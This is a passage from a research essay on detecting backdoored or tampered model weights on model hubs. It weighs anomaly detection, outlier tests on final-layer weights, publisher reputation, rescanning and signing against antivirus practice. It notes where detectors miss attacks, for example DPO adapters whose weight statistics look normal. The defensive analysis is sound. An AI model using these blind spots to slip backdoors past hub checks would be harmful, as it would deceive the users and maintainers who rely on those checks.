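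A hub would probably gain more by combining different kinds of check. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that weight-based methods and methods that run the model missed different things. Ponte and colleagues saw a similar but inconsistent benefit with malware they had altered to fool a static classifier. Some alterations left traces that matched a signature the original program had not matched, but others stopped a signature from matching.

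### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection suits a hub that has no real tampered models to learn from. In Paul's design, it is also the only protection against an unfamiliar training method. But it works only if tampered models look unusual and most clean ones don't.

The second condition has long been a problem in network security. Axelsson notes that judging an anomaly detector requires a well-founded idea of what is normal for the system, and in 1999 knew of only one method whose developers had tried to evaluate it that way. A login at three in the morning may come from an intruder or from an employee working late. Model hubs have the same problem, because the first harmless adapter of a new type is as unfamiliar as an attack.

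The first condition can fail too. Paul's pilot study compared three healthy adapters with four DPO adapters trained for 50 to 600 steps on reversed preferences. After 600 steps, the size of the weight changes and two measures of their shape were within 4 percent of the healthy average, even though Paul reports that the model's behaviour had diverged most by then. An anomaly detector using only these measures would probably have passed the most harmful adapter in the group.

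The pilot had only seven adapters, and its behavioural test, a test for sycophancy, ranked them almost in reverse (AUC 0.083). The main experiment better supports the claim about behaviour, because harmful compliance rose with training before levelling off at 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

Paul's classifier could still tell the pilot adapters apart because they differed in how their changes varied from layer to layer. Averaging across layers can remove this difference, since changes of size 2 and 4 in two layers have the same average as changes of 4 and 2. An anomaly detector could examine each layer separately, but this makes false alarms harder to control. Paul's adapters have up to 448 nonzero singular values. If these values followed independent bell curves, and the detector flagged an adapter when any value was more than three standard deviations from its average, it would flag 70 percent of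 clean adapters.

Bringing that down to 1 percent would require a limit of about 4.2 standard deviations, which would let smaller changes through. Real singular values vary together, so the actual numbers would differ. But a detector that checks many places for anything unusual still has to ignore all but the largest anomalies.

One TrojAI team avoided this problem by looking for a specific anomaly in a classifier's final layer, where each possible label has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes the network give every image the same label, the network has to assign that label to a much wider range of inputs than the others. When the numbers entering the layer can't be negative, the sum of that label's row tends to become unusually large.

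The team applied Dixon's Q-test, which checks whether one number in a small set is an outlier:

```
Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)
```

If the row sums for five labels are 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 and 6.0, then Q = 3.5/4.0, or about 0.88, and the last label looks suspicious. If the last sum is 2.6 instead, Q is only about 0.17.

The test is fast and compares labels within one model, so in principle it needs no other models. But normal variation differs between designs and datasets, and Reese and colleagues recommend setting a threshold with many clean and backdoored networks. Their description includes no detection rates.

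The test would help little with the bookkeeping adapter. LoRA adapters often change only the attention matrices, as those in PADBench do, which would leave the final layer identical to the base model's. A chatbot's backdoor can also produce a whole sentence or a change of tone, which doesn't correspond to any one row.

Khilar's scanner, which compares how a model and clean fine-tunes treat each token, is better evidence for anomaly detection on language models. Its success on ordinary backdoors suggests that anomaly detection works best when it targets one well-defined effect. A general anomaly score is more useful for choosing which uploads to test than for rejecting them.

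### Reputation and rescanning

A hub could also judge an upload by its publisher's history. The account's age, its earlier uploads and the number of downloads are very easy to check, and a new account might justify a behavioural test. But popularity is weak evidence of safety. The Mir2k account activated its malicious templates days after publishing its models, and every download in the meantime would have improved their reputation.

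This delay also shows why one scan at upload isn't enough. Hugging Face's scan after each change could have caught this case if the scanner had recognised malicious templates. Even unchanged weights are worth rescanning when the hub improves its scanner. But rescanning all 3.27 million repositories would produce about 3,300 false alarms each time, even at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, so the hub would need to review new alarms on popular models first.

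Rescanning helps antivirus companies partly because they learn from each other's discoveries. Hubs could also exchange tampered models, but they would first need to find some outside the laboratory.

### Signing and provenance

A digital signature lets users check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. If the hub has confirmed that the key belongs to a certain company, users can also tell the company's model from an imitation.

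The signature doesn't show that the company's model is clean. The company may have started from a tampered base model or trained on poisoned data. An employee may have added the backdoor before the company signed the file, or someone may have stolen the signing key. In the loan example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm that planted the backdoor could sign the classifier with its own key.

Provenance is a record of where a model came from, including its base model, training data and training method. Reese and colleagues recommend checking it as one of several defences, but consider it impractical for a single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. A signed record proves who made these claims but doesn't prove that they are true. The hub can check some of them, such as whether a base model's file matches the original, but it would usually have to trust the uploader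 about the training data.

Signing is still useful after analysts find a backdoor in one model. They can immediately look for other models signed with the same key or built on the same base model. A known publisher also has more to lose than an anonymous account. A valid signature from an unknown uploader gives almost no information about the weights.

### Antivirus components and their counterparts

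Most parts of an antivirus system have a possible counterpart at a model hub, but the evidence for them varies widely:

| Antivirus component | Counterpart at a hub | Evidence that it would detect tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of known files | Comparing file hashes | Strong for exact copies, none for a retrained backdoor |
| Static classifier | Weight scanner | Strong for familiar attacks, weak for new attacks and training methods |
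| Emulation or sandbox | Trigger search and behavioural tests | Moderate for fixed trigger phrases, weak for topics and styles |
| Static filter before emulation | Weight screening before trigger inversion | Some for each stage, none for the combination |
| Separate detector for each polymorphic engine | Separate classifier for each training method | Weak, from one small study with broken steering adapters |
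| Several antivirus engines | Ensemble of different detectors | Moderate within a competition round, none for real uploads |
| Anomaly detection | Comparison with clean fine-tunes | Moderate for one specific effect in small models, weak as a general test |
| File reputation | Account history and downloads | None |
| Shared malware samples | Shared collections of tampered models | Moderate for laboratory backdoors, none for real attacks |
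| Later rescanning | Rescanning after the file or scanner changes | Indirect, from malware and malicious templates |
| Code signing | Signed models and provenance records | None, because they identify the publisher and the claimed origin |
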